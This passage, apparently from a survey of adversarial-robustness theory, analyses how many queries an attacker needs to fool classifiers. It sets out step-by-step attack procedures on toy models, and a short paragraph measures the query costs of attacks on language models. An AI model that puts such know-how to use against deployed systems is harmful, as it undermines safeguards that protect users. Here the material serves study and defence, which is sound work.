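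Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a sounder version for a target with K possible values. If the values are equally likely, the attacker needs at least ((1 − e) log₂ K − 1)/I queries, where I is the leak per query. For 1,024 pockets, the first answer leaks only 0.0112 bits and later answers leak less on average, so the formula gives 797 queries, much closer to the true 1,013 than the 10 from Theorem 1. In general, I has to be the largest leak at any stage of the attack, because a query can leak more once the attacker has learned something. I_max in the proof describes only the start. For example, suppose a prize lies in one of ten boxes and each question may name up to three of them. The first question yields at most 0.88 bits, but a well-chosen second one yields 0.97 on average.

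Theorem 1 gives the stronger bound when the attacker is allowed to fail often. Suppose there are K = 2⁵⁰ equally likely error sets, each requires a different map, and each answer is one bit. At a failure probability of 0.01, Theorem 1 gives a lower bound of 50 queries and the K-valued formula gives 49. At 0.99, Theorem 1 still gives 44, while the K-valued formula gives a negative number.

Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leak per query for seven language models and plotted it against the number of queries that attacks needed, on logarithmic scales. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak, the slope should be −1. The slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97 for attacks that adapted to earlier replies, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks with a fixed list of queries. Attacks with access to only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. Access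 to token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and access to the model's visible reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

These slopes support the inverse relation but cannot test the numerator log₂(1/e). The measured T also wasn't quite the theorem's T, because it was a label for whether a reply counted as a success, while the theorem's T is one hidden quantity that stays the same throughout the attack.

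### Accurate classifiers with errors close by

To apply Theorem 1, one has to find an upper limit on s that holds for every ε-perturbation. Theorem 4 of Głuch and Urbanke gets one from the classifier's accuracy. It requires three things of the learning algorithm:

- At every point within distance ε of a possible input, the trained classifier is wrong with probability at most Cδ, where C is a constant and the probability runs over training samples.
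- With probability at least 0.99, the adversarial risk is at least η.
- With probability at least 0.99, the risk is at most δ.

Then, for α = 1/2 and κ = 0.01,

q ≥ log₂(η/(3Cδ)).

The proof starts from a fixed map p that sends each input x to a point within distance ε. The classifier is wrong at that point with probability at most Cδ. Averaged over inputs and training samples, the share of inputs that p sends into the error set is therefore at most Cδ. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches a value t with probability at most its average divided by t. To succeed on a classifier with adversarial risk η or more, p must send at least η/2 of the inputs into the error set, which happens with probability at most 2Cδ/η.

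The rest of the proof counts leaves, as before. The attacker succeeds with probability 0.99 and the adversarial risk is at least η with probability 0.99, so both happen with probability at least 0.98. Hence 0.98 ≤ 2^q · 2Cδ/η, which gives q ≥ log₂(0.49 η/(Cδ)). Głuch and Urbanke use slightly looser estimates and round the 0.49 down to 1/3. The inequality holds without the condition on the risk, but that condition gives δ its meaning.

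The theorem describes a common situation, in which a classifier makes very few errors but most inputs are near one. Głuch and Urbanke take it as a sign that accuracy and robustness need not conflict, because security against a query-limited attacker grows with accuracy. But this security grows very slowly. With η = 1/2 and C = 1, a risk of 1% guarantees 5 queries, and each halving of the risk adds one. A guarantee of 1,000 queries would require a risk of about 10⁻³⁰².

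The result depends mostly on the constant C, which expresses the assumption that the learner's mistakes are unpredictable and that they are not much more common just outside the data than within it. A learner that always makes the same mistake violates the first part of this assumption for any useful C, and an attacker can exploit that mistake without a query. Test accuracy does not measure C, because an attacker may move inputs to points that never otherwise occur as inputs.

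### Sixty-four queries for a quadratic network

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on a task where one can check such conditions. Inputs lie on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, with equal probability, and the label tells which sphere. Their quadratic network squares the values in its single hidden layer and adds them up. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

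a₁z₁² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network classifies every input correctly exactly when all the coefficients lie between 1/1.69 ≈ 0.59 and 1.

After the network was trained on a million examples, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside this range. It still made no errors on 20 million random inputs, because coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out on a typical input. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. With adversarial risk 1/2 and C = 1, Theorem 4 gives a lower bound of log₂(0.5/(3 × 10⁻²⁰)) = 63.9, or 64 queries. An attacker could make that many queries in moments, so theGUARANTEE is weak even for a network this accurate. Papernot and colleagues, by comparison, labelled 6,400 images to build their substitute for a commercial digit classifier.

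The inputs to this calculation are also doubtful. Gilmer and colleagues give an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in the text but 10⁻¹¹ in the caption to their histogram of coefficients, and the second figure would lower the bound to 34 queries. Głuch and Urbanke put the adversarial risk of the quadratic network at 1/2 for ε ≈ 0.18. But Gilmer and colleagues report that distance for a different network, one with ReLU units, where it is the average distance along the inner sphere to the nearest error they could find. Their general bound implies only that the average distance is at most about 0.41 for an error rate of 10⁻²⁰.

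The larger problem is C. Training is equally likely to produce the ellipsoid in any orientation, so the probability that a given point is misclassified equals the share of points at its radius that are misclassified. C is at most 2 as long as the attacker stays on the two spheres, but an ε-perturbation may leave them. The normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues used for their error rate also works at other radii. Suppose the coefficients average 0.80, the midpoint of the correct range, with just enough spread to produce an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ on the inner sphere. Then about 4% of points at radius 1.1 are misclassified, which makes C about 4 × 10¹⁸ and lowers the bound from 64 queries to 2.

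In their appendix, Głuch and Urbanke apply Theorem 4 to this network with ε = 0.1 and assume that C is constant. They say this is consistent with the experiments, but this estimate suggests that the assumption fails badly. With an average coefficient of 0.80, the ellipsoid typically lies at a radius of about 1.12, while the true label changes at 1.15. Moving every inner input straight outward by 0.14 would put about 93% of them into the error set without any queries. The 64-query figure makes sense only for an attacker that has to stay on the spheres.

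### Hiding the boundary with a random partition

Uncertainty can come from training, but a defender can also create it by adding random bits. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, describe a way to do this on top of any existing classifier f. Theorem 3 of their later paper restates the result in terms of query complexity.

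The argument starts from randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to an input many times and returns the label that a classifier f gives most often. Smoothing can make an accurate classifier inaccurate. Suppose the inputs fill two discs of radius 1 with centres 4 units apart, and f labels the left disc −1 and the rest of the plane +1, which is correct for every input. With enough noise, most of the noisy copies of any input land outside the left disc, so the smoothed classifier always answers +1 and gets half of all inputs wrong. In high dimensions, smoothing can multiply the risk by a factor exponential in the dimension, even if the vote counts only noisy copies that land where inputs occur.

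The alternative is to vote within fixed cells. Let γ be the distance between the two classes. (Głuch and Urbanke write ε for this gap and ε′ for the attacker's move, which remains ε here.) The defence works as follows:

1. Divide the space at random into cells of diameter at most γ, and keep the division secret.
2. For each cell, find the label that f gives to the majority of the inputs that fall there.
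3. Answer every query in the cell with that label.

The risk of the new classifier g is at most twice the risk of f. No cell is wider than the gap between the classes, so all the inputs in a cell belong to one class (apart from borderline cases of probability zero), and g misclassifies them only if f misclassifies at least half of them. If the classes are not fully separated, the bound on the risk grows by 2S(γ), where S(γ) is the smallest share of inputs that must be removed to leave a gap of γ.

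The protection comes from the random walls between cells. A suitable partition separates any two given points at distance t with probability at most of order t√d/γ, where d is the dimension. An attacker that doesn't know the partition and moves an input by ε therefore changes its cell with probability at most of order ε√d/γ. Over k attempts the chances add up to at most k times as much. The attacker thus needs on the order of

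γ/(√d · ε)

queries, or ε/(√d · ε′) in the notation of Theorem 3. The defender can also draw a new partition after every k queries, so that the attacker has to start again.

### How much protection this gives

The table gives the largest attacker move, as a share of the gap between the classes, for which the defence guarantees a given number of queries. These values are calculated with the unknown constant in the bound set to 1.

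| Inputs | Dimension | 1 query | 10 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 2 | 71% | 7.1% | 0.71% |
| The concentric spheres | 500 | 4.5% | 0.45% | 0.045% |
| Colour images, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 1.8% | 0.18% | 0.018% |
| Colour images, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.26% | 0.026% | 0.0026% |

The gap between the spheres is 0.3, so an attacker is guaranteed to need at least ten queries only if its moves are limited to 0.0013. The best possible classifier for this task, a sphere of radius 1.15, withstands moves of up to 0.15 even if the attacker knows everything about it.

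Limiting the number of queries also improves the guarantee only while that number is small. In 2019, Głuch and Urbanke proved that a similar partition keeps the expected adversarial risk below twice the risk of f plus a term of order dε/γ, even if the attacker knows where every wall is. The corresponding term after k queries is k√d · ε/γ, so once k exceeds √d (about 22 in 500 dimensions), the guarantee against the fully informed attacker is stronger, up to constants. The two guarantees rest on different partitions, and Głuch and Urbanke leave open whether a single partition provides both.

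There are also gaps between the 2019 result and Theorem 3, which is presented as a simple rephrasing of it. The 2019 argument concerns queries that are themselves attempted attacks, each within ε of a random input. A q-bounded adversary may query anywhere, and a more distant query can test many walls at once. Suppose the cells form a grid of cubes in 500 dimensions and the label changes beyond every wall around some input. A query displaced by ε in all 500 coordinates reveals whether any wall on that side is within ε. If one is, about nine more queries find it by repeatedly halving the list of coordinates. The 2019 argument adds up the chances that single short moves succeed, so it doesn't cover such a search.

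Theorem 3 also fails when the adversarial risk is zero. Suppose all inputs sit at two points on a line, γ apart, f makes no errors, and the defence cuts the line into intervals of length γ with randomly placed boundaries. If the attacker's moves are shorter than γ/200, the boundaries are out of reach of both points in at least 99% of draws. The adversarial risk and the query complexity are then both zero, even though the formula gives a query complexity of order 200 or more. The partition still guarantees an absolute limit on how many inputs short attempted moves can spoil.

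The defence is hard to run because the defender needs unlabelled inputs from a cell to find its majority label. A cell of diameter 0.3 covers less than one part in 10²⁶⁰ of a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, so practically every cell would be empty in any real data set. Głuch and Urbanke suggest sampling points uniformly from the cell instead, which needs no data, but then they can no longer prove that the new classifier is accurate. The defence is more practical when the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, because fewer cells then matter.

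A cleverer partition would not remove the factor √d. Mathematicians call the best achievable factor the separation modulus of a space, and *Extension, separation and isomorphic reverse isoperimetry* (2021) contains lower bounds on it for spaces of matrices. For n × n matrices under Euclidean distance, where the dimension is d = n², the lower bound is of order n = √d. The formula in *The separation modulus of unitarily invariant matrix norms* (Gunes and Naor, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds of the same order. A general defence that forces an attacker to make a number of queries exponential in d would have to hide more than the position of the walls between cells. Głuch and Urbanke hope for such a defence, which they say would arguably solve the problem of adversarial robustness.

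## Nearest-neighbour classification on two parallel lines

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training points and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Its decision boundary depends entirely on where those points lie, which the attacker doesn't know. Głuch and Urbanke used this classifier to show that the randomness of training, without any deliberate defence, can make the number of queries an attacker needs grow in proportion to the size of the training set.

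The task is a longer version of the earlier two-segment example. Inputs come uniformly from two parallel segments of length m, a distance z apart, with label −1 on the lower segment and +1 on the upper one. The learner receives about 2m training points, so neighbouring points on a line are one unit apart on average. The attacker may move each input by up to z/10, which is too little to cross the halfway height where the true label changes. By Theorem 2, if z is larger than some constant, an attacker with error probability κ = 0.1 and an approximation constant α close enough to 1 needs at least c·m queries, where c depends only on z.

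### Errors in the gaps between training points

Suppose first that training points fill the lower line completely. A point at height y is then at distance y from the nearest lower training point. Its distance from an upper training point that lies u to one side is √(u² + (z − y)²). The lower one is closer when

y < z/2 + u²/(2z).

The right-hand side is a parabola that is lowest directly below the upper training point, at height z/2, and rises on both sides. The classifier wrongly returns −1 for every point in the upper half that lies below the parabolas of all the upper training points. This error region peaks midway between two neighbouring training points, and a wider gap makes the peak higher. The peak comes within z/10 of the upper line only if the gap is longer than 4√5z/5, or about 1.79z. If the gap is longer than 2z, the peak crosses the line and the classifier misclassifies some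 unperturbed inputs.

An attacker who knows the training points can calculate all this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) explains that the decision boundary consists of pieces of the Voronoi diagram, which divides space into one cell per training point, and that the shortest successful move is to the nearest cell of the other class. An attacker who doesn't know the training points has to find the gaps that are long enough to attack, which make up about 2.8% of all gaps at z = 2.

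The error region in a gap depends only on the two training points at its ends and on the lower training points roughly opposite it. An attacker who queries one gap therefore learns practically nothing about another gap a hundred units away. Głuch and Urbanke call this property locality, and it causes the attacker's uncertainty here.

The segments have to lengthen as the training set grows, or the attack would disappear. On two segments of length 100, one unit apart, with 100 training points on each, about 17% of gaps are long enough to attack. With 1,000 points on each, the chance that even one gap is long enough is about 1 in 30,000. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) shows more generally that nearest neighbours become robust on well-separated classes as the sample grows.

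*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) distinguishes weaknesses caused by the data distribution from those caused by too few samples. On the two lines, the cause is too few samples. The paper's repair for nearest neighbours removes training points that lie too close to points with the opposite label. Later guarantees reviewed in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) also rely on this kind of pruning. Such pruning would remove nothing on the two lines, because points with opposite labels are never closer than z.

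### From random gaps to order m queries

The proof of Theorem 2 shows that the highest risk any fixed ε-perturbation can achieve is almost always below the adversarial risk.

The proof first replaces the 2m training points with a Poisson process, in which points fall independently along each line at an average rate of one per unit length. The total number of points now varies around 2m, typically by about √(2m), but the gaps between neighbouring points have independent lengths, and each is longer than l with probability e^(−l). Głuch and Urbanke don't convert the result back to a sample of exactly 2m points, but this is easy to do. A Poisson sample has exactly 2m points with probability about 1/√(4πm), so fixing the total can raise the probability of an unlikely event by a factor of at most about √(4πm). For m = 1,000,000, this lowers the final bound by 12 queries.

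Now take any fixed map and an input on the upper line. The map sends this input to a height of at least 0.9z. That destination can lie in the error set only if there is no upper training point within 2z/√5, or about 0.894z, on either side of it. Away from the ends of the line, the probability of this is at most

b = e^(−4√5z/5).

By symmetry, the same holds for the lower line, so no fixed map can move more than a fraction b of all inputs into the error set on average.

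The counting bound from the previous section depends on how often a map does unusually well by chance, so knowing its average performance is not enough. A map may suit some places better than others, and each gap begins where the last one ended, so the contributions of successive gaps are not independent. Głuch and Urbanke therefore sort the gaps into k groups, each containing every k-th gap. Over k gaps, the uncertainty in position grows to about √k. A map tuned to particular places then gains a factor of at most 1 + z/√k on the next gap in the group, regardless of the earlier gaps. With k large enough, a Chernoff argument (a standard way to show that a sum of many terms rarely strays far from its average) applies to each group.

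The adversarial risk is larger than b because a fully informed attacker knows where each peak is. An input slightly to the left of a peak may fail to reach the error region when moved straight down, but reach it when moved down and to the right. A fixed map sets the direction for each input in advance, without information about which side the peak is on.

Gaps on the lower line shrink the error regions above them, so the proof moves each parabola inwards by a small distance ρ. A point below the shifted parabolas is certain to be misclassified if some lower training point lies within √(0.1ρz) of the spot directly beneath it. For large z, the expected adversarial risk is still at least (1 + g)b, for some g > 0 that depends on z.

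Two events are therefore exponentially unlikely in m: that a given fixed map reaches (1 + g/2)b, and that the adversarial risk falls below (1 + 2g/3)b. Unless one of them happens, the map's share of the adversarial risk is below

α = (1 + g/2)/(1 + 2g/3),

which is less than 1. (The paper prints this ratio as λ, but it is the value of 1 − λ.) The success rate s of the best zero-query attack at this α is thus at most C·e^(−c′m), for constants that depend on z. The counting bound turns this into a number of queries proportional to m.

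### A straight push towards the other line

The theorem holds for α = 1 − λ(z), while the basic definition of query complexity uses α = 1/2. This difference matters because an attack can move every input straight towards the other line by z/10 without making any queries. If the other line is full of training points, this attack pushes a share b of inputs into the error set, which is the highest average that any fixed map can achieve.

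Głuch and Urbanke don't calculate what share of the adversarial risk this is. The figures below come from a separate calculation that uses their formulas for a single gap and ignores gaps on the other line and the ends of the segments.

| z | Risk without any move | Straight push (b) | Adversarial risk | Share reached by the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 87% |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 73% |
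| 10 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 59% |
| 15 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹² | 4.5 × 10⁻¹² | 50% |

At z = 2, an attacker needs no queries for any α up to about 0.87. For α = 1/2 it doesn't have to move any inputs, because the classifier's ordinary mistakes already make up 57% of the adversarial risk. The push achieves less than half of the adversarial risk only when z exceeds about 15, where fewer than one input in 10¹¹ is vulnerable.

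Gaps on the other line matter at small z. At z = 2 they reduce the straight push from 0.028 to about 0.023. They also reduce the adversarial risk, so the 87% figure is approximate.

For large m, the query complexity is therefore zero as long as α is below the share of the adversarial risk that the push reaches. Above that share, a sharper version of the proof should give order m queries, because both the best fixed map and the adversarial risk stay close to their averages. These queries gain the attacker only the remaining part of the adversarial risk, which is about 13% at z = 2.

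### How much protection order m gives

The constant in front of m shrinks very quickly as z grows. If no gap is long enough to attack, the adversarial risk is zero and every map counts as a success. This happens with probability about e^(−2mb), so s can't be smaller than that, and the counting bound can't exceed about 2.9·b·m queries. With a million training points, this maximum is about 40,000 queries at z = 2 and 190 at z = 5. At z = 10 the bound is uninformative, since a classifier trained on a million points would most likely have no gap long enough to attack.

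The proof also needs a large z. It allows so much for gaps on the other line that its estimate of the adversarial risk exceeds b only once z reaches a value between 25 and 30. The adversarial risk there is below 10⁻¹⁹, so a training set would need more than 10¹⁹ points to have even one expected vulnerable gap. This is probably a weakness of the estimates rather than the claim, because the uncertainty about which way to move also exists at small z.

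The true query complexity may be well above the lower bound that counting gives. To improve on the straight push, an attacker has to find the long gaps, and most queries will land where there are none. The answers to those queries each carry much less than one bit of information, as with the many pockets in the previous section.

Order m queries are also enough. The attacker can lay a fine grid of test points over the two strips that inputs can reach. For a fixed z and any α below 1, this takes a constant number of queries per unit of length. Dickerson, Eppstein and Goodrich (2010), in *Cloning Voronoi Diagrams via Retroactive Data Structures*, studied a similar problem in which each answer identifies the nearest of n hidden points in the plane by a unique label. They copy the whole Voronoi diagram to accuracy δ with order n·log(1/δ) queries. If each answer also gives the point's exact location,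 3n queries produce a perfect copy.

All these query counts are for a map that covers the whole distribution. An attacker who wants to fool the classifier on one given input needs to explore only the neighbourhood of that input, and the number of queries needed doesn't grow with m.

### Other learners on the same lines

A learner that fits a separating line to the same data has a query complexity that doesn't grow with m. The two binary searches from the earlier example still find the line, but an attacker can find nearly all the adversarial examples without them by moving points straight towards it. Moving sideways as well gains almost nothing because the line is so flat, whereas an attacker on the nearest-neighbour classifier who knows which way to move can exploit the peaks in its boundary between training points. The separating line's adversarial risk can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending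 on where it runs.

The maximum-margin line of a support vector machine does better than both because, with enough training data, its adversarial risk for moves of z/10 is zero.

Głuch and Urbanke conclude from such comparisons that some learners are inherently more robust than others against attackers with limited queries. On this task, however, the learner with the highest query complexity is not the safest. At z = 2, the nearest-neighbour classifier gets about 2% of inputs wrong even without an attack, while the maximum-margin line gets none wrong even under attack. Comparing learners by query complexity is useful only when their adversarial risks are similar.

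### More than two dimensions

Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that nearest-neighbour classifiers behave similarly in higher dimensions. Assuming this, they apply the order-m bound to the concentric spheres, where they say nearest neighbours might need 2^Θ(d log d) training points in d dimensions, and obtain a query complexity of the same order. No defender could collect that many training points in 500 dimensions.

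They also cite experiments in which nearest neighbours were hard to attack without inside knowledge. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, built adversarial images of handwritten digits against one kind of model and tried them on others. Nearest neighbours resisted these transferred attacks better than linear models and decision trees did, and Wang and colleagues report similar results. But neural networks, which don't have a local decision rule like nearest neighbours do, resisted the attacks best, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the images. The experiments also tested particular attacks, so they are weak evidence of how many queries the best attacker would need.

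The closest recent theory is in *Learning Nearest-Neighbor Maps from Adaptive Queries* (Black and So, 2026), which studies how many queries it takes to recover n hidden points exactly if each answer reveals the hidden point nearest to the query. The worst-case number is proportional to n times the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central one. The kissing number is 6 in the plane, 240 in 8 dimensions and 196,560 in 24, and grows exponentially with the dimension.

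Finding even two hidden points in a ball can require exponentially many queries. Suppose one point is at the centre and the other is somewhere on the surface. A query reveals the outer point only if its direction is within 60° of that point, and in d dimensions the share of directions this close shrinks like (√3/2)^d. In 100 dimensions, the search takes on the order of two million queries.

These results make it plausible that high dimensions help the defender, but they don't prove the conjecture. The learner in Black and So's model receives more informative answers than class labels, which makes their lower bounds stronger. However, that learner must find every hidden point in the worst case, while an attacker only needs a map that works on most random training sets. Black and So leave open whether randomly placed points are easier to find.

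## One hidden error region on a sphere

Głuch and Urbanke proved their nearest-neighbour bound only in the plane. In high dimensions, they proved a bound for a simpler problem, in which all of a classifier's errors lie in one region of a sphere. The attacker knows the region's size and shape but not its direction, and learning the direction takes a number of queries proportional to the dimension.

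### Two concentric spheres

The problem simplifies a 2018 task from Gilmer and colleagues that used two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. At the time, many researchers blamed adversarial examples on flaws in the networks, such as behaving too much like linear functions, or on inputs outside the region where data occur. Gilmer and colleagues suspected that high-dimensional geometry was enough to cause them. Their ReLU network, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million random inputs, even though the average distance to an error on the inner sphere was only 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

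The task Głuch and Urbanke study is rotationally symmetric, so rotating a whole training set about the origin doesn't change how likely it is to be drawn. If the learner, given the rotated set, returns the same classifier rotated in the same way, then every orientation of the error set is equally likely. They argue that any reasonable way of training a quadratic network behaves like this when the training set is rotated.

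Some training methods have this rotational symmetry, but the one Gilmer and colleagues used does not. According to *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020), stochastic gradient descent has it if the network is fully connected and its initial weights are Gaussian. Adam, a popular variant that rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, is symmetric only under swapping coordinates and flipping their signs. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that the symmetry fails for general rotations. Gilmer and colleagues trained with Adam, so their networks' errors may be more common in some directions than in others. A defender can restore the symmetry by applying a secret random rotation to every input before training.

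### The problem Cap(δ)

A quadratic network's error set is the difference between a ball and an ellipsoid, which is awkward to analyse, so Głuch and Urbanke replace it with a single spherical cap. Let u be a random direction, and call the inner product ⟨x, u⟩ the *height* of a point x. In the distributional attack problem Cap(δ), a coin flip selects one of the two spheres, and the classifier is wrong on the fraction δ of that sphere that lies above a certain height. The error region also extends slightly inside and outside the sphere, covering radii from about 0.88 to 1.15 for the inner sphere. The classifier makes no other errors, so Cap(0.01) has a risk of 0.005.

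The attacker can move an input just far enough to lift it from height 0 into a cap on the inner sphere. Half of that sphere has positive height, so half of it is vulnerable. A cap on the outer sphere starts 30% higher, and moves of the same length can reach it from only about 30% of that sphere. The attack and the lower bound work the same way for both spheres, and the numbers below are for the inner sphere.

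### Why a small cap is close to half the sphere

On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at height 0.98, so most points are a long way from it. In d dimensions the squares of a point's d coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. Its distribution is close to a normal distribution with that standard deviation. The top 1% of a normal distribution begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so a 1% cap begins at a height of about

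2.33/√d.

This is 0.104 in 500 dimensions and 0.023 in 10,000 dimensions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves the same formula for a solid ball, with a correction that vanishes as d grows.

Among all error sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap has the largest average distance from a random input. Gilmer and colleagues take this from an isoperimetric theorem. They also trained 60 networks of three designs on the task, using samples of different sizes. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to that of a cap of the same size, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. This gives some support to using caps as a model, but only for distance.

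The sphere result is less informative about photographs. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set for handwritten digits that covers 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59. A convolutional network they trained had 0.7% errors at an average distance of only 1.3, much closer than geometry required. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews later theorems that make adversarial examples unavoidable for other spread-out distributions, and a reply showing that they are avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice by itself.

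### Averaging the errors

From here on, we measure lengths in steps of 1/√d. The heights of random inputs then follow a standard normal distribution, the 1% cap starts at a height of 2.33 steps, and the attacker can move each input by 2.33 steps.

Lemma 5 of Głuch and Urbanke gives an attack on Cap(0.01):

1. Choose a number of random points proportional to d on each sphere, and query all of them.
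2. Average the points that the classifier gets wrong. Call the result v.
3. Move every input as far as allowed in the direction of v, while keeping it on its sphere.

A single error gives little information about the direction u. Its height along u averages 2.67 steps, but its distance from the centre is √d steps, or 22.4 in 500 dimensions. The angle between the error and u is therefore about 83°, hardly better than the roughly 90° expected for a random direction.

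Averaging helps because all the errors have a large height, while the rest of their coordinates are random and mostly cancel. The average of k errors still has a height of about 2.67 steps, but its sideways part shrinks from √d steps to about √(d/k). The cosine of the angle between v and u is then approximately

1/√(1 + d/(7.1k)).

A push along v raises each input by 2.33 steps times this cosine. With 500 dimensions, this works out as follows:

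| Errors averaged | Expected queries on the sphere with the cap | Angle to u | Share of the adversarial risk reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 83° | 4% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 69° | 13% |
| 72 | 7,200 | 45° | 50% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 21° | 88% |

To reach α = 1/2, the attacker needs a direction within about 45° of u, which takes about d/7 errors. Głuch and Urbanke prove that order d queries achieve α = 1/2 with error probability κ = 0.01, once d exceeds some constant. The attacker can fix all the queries in advance, since none depends on an earlier answer. The attack takes order d² time because it handles order d points with d coordinates each. Moving an input afterwards takes order d operations.

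### Two caps that one map cannot satisfy

Lemma 1 shows that an attacker with α close enough to 1 needs at least on the order of d queries, even if it is allowed to fail with probability 2/3. The counting bound of Theorem 1 reduces the proof to showing that any fixed ε-perturbation works for only an exponentially small share of the possible directions.

When two caps on the inner sphere have directions at right angles, a quarter of the sphere has positive height in both directions. An input there can reach either cap, but may not be able to reach both at once. An input at height 0 in both directions would have to climb 2.33 steps in each, which takes a move of 3.29 steps. A fixed map has to choose one cap for such an input. By a numerical estimate, these conflicts affect about 12% of the sphere, so the map cannot push the full 50% into both caps. At least one cap gets at most about 44%, which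 is 88% of the adversarial risk.

A map that almost fully exploits one cap therefore fails for every cap nearly perpendicular to it. In high dimensions, nearly all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, and the share of exceptions shrinks exponentially with d. The number of queries must then be at least proportional to d.

The constants in Głuch and Urbanke's proof are poor. It counts only a small part of the conflicts, about 0.04% of the sphere, so as written it requires α above roughly 0.9996. It also uses only directions within 1.8° of a right angle. In 500 dimensions, these make up about 52% of all directions, and the resulting lower bound on the number of queries is negative. The proof would need about 13,000 dimensions to guarantee a lower bound of ten queries.

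Głuch and Urbanke also say that limiting the attacker to fewer than order d queries lets the classifier withstand moves √d times longer than against a fully informed attacker. This appears to be a mistake, because a fully informed attacker facing a 1% cap needs moves of 0.27 steps just to double the share of errors on the sphere to 2%, and that distance is also of order 1/√d. The gain from limiting queries is closer to a factor of nine in any dimension.

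### Extending the lower bound to α = 1/2

Lemma 5 describes an attack for α = 1/2, but Lemma 1 rules out attacks that use fewer queries only for α close to 1. An attacker who only wants to achieve half of the adversarial risk might therefore need far fewer than order d queries.

The following sketch of an argument, which is not in their paper, closes this gap. It applies to any fixed α above the zero-query share. In high dimensions this share is about 0.02, because a map that moves nothing leaves 1% of the sphere in the cap and the maximum is 50%. In 500 dimensions an attacker can get slightly more without queries by moving every input straight outwards, but this advantage disappears as d grows.

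Take α = 1/2, so the map has to push 25% of the sphere into a cap. Suppose one map does this for N caps whose directions are all at right angles to each other. The move applied to an input has a component in each of these directions, and the squares of the components add up to at most the square of the move's length. At most three components can therefore exceed half of that length, since four would already use up more than the total. For all the other caps, the move raises the input by at most 1.16 steps, so the input reaches the cap only if it started at a height of at least 1.16 steps. Only 12.2% of inputs start that high. Averaged over the N caps, the share of the sphere pushed into a cap is thus at most

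0.122 + 3/N.

This has to be at least 0.25, so N is at most 23.

For a smaller α, the same argument works if we replace one half of the move's length with a smaller fraction. At α = 0.1, a fraction of one fifth gives a limit of about 1,300 caps. As the fraction shrinks, the share of inputs that start high enough approaches 1%, so the limit is finite for every α above 0.02.

This limit bounds s, the share of all directions for which the map works at α = 1/2. If 24 directions are drawn at random, the map works for all of them with probability s²⁴. In high dimensions, the 24 directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other, and the probability of an exception shrinks exponentially with d. The limit of 23 caps still holds when the deviations from right angles are small enough, so the map can't work for all 24 directions unless an exception occurs. Therefore s²⁴ is at most the probability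 of an exception, and s also shrinks exponentially with d. The counting bound then gives order d queries for any fixed κ below 1.

This argument settles the growth rate, but its constants are as bad as those of Lemma 1: it guarantees less than one query per thousand dimensions. Even with better constants, the counting bound could not give more than about d/2 queries at α = 1/2, because a map that pushes every input in one direction works for all caps centered within 45° of that direction, which are roughly a 2^(−d/2) fraction of all caps.

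### Finding an error and learning the direction

Most of the averaging attack's queries are on points that the classifier gets right. In 500 dimensions the attack needs about 72 errors, and finding each one takes around 100 queries on the sphere with the cap. The attacker also has to query the other sphere, which brings the total to about 14,000. In general the attack needs order d/δ queries, and "order d" omits the factor 1/δ because δ is fixed at 0.01.

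Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, studied a closely related problem. Their learner has to reconstruct a halfspace, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, from labels when only a fraction p of d-dimensional Gaussian inputs lies on its rarer side. If the learner can only ask about points from a random pool, it needs about d/p labels, up to logarithmic factors, unless the pool is exponentially large. Points in such a pool are nearly at right angles to each other, so finding one rare point hardly helps to find the next. About 1/p + d queries are enough if the learner can query any point, and the 1/p term comes from the search for the first rare point. A learner that gets a few rare examples from elsewhere, such as an old data set, can skip this search.

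An attacker on the cap can separate the two costs in the same way:

1. Query random inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. This takes about 200 queries on average.
2. Move along the sphere from this error towards a correctly classified point, and find the edge of the cap by repeated halving. About 15 queries are enough.
3. Starting from the edge, increase one coordinate at a time by 0.3 and query the result. An error means that u is positive in that coordinate, and a correct answer means that it is negative. This takes 500 queries.
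4. Push every input in the direction given by these 500 signs.

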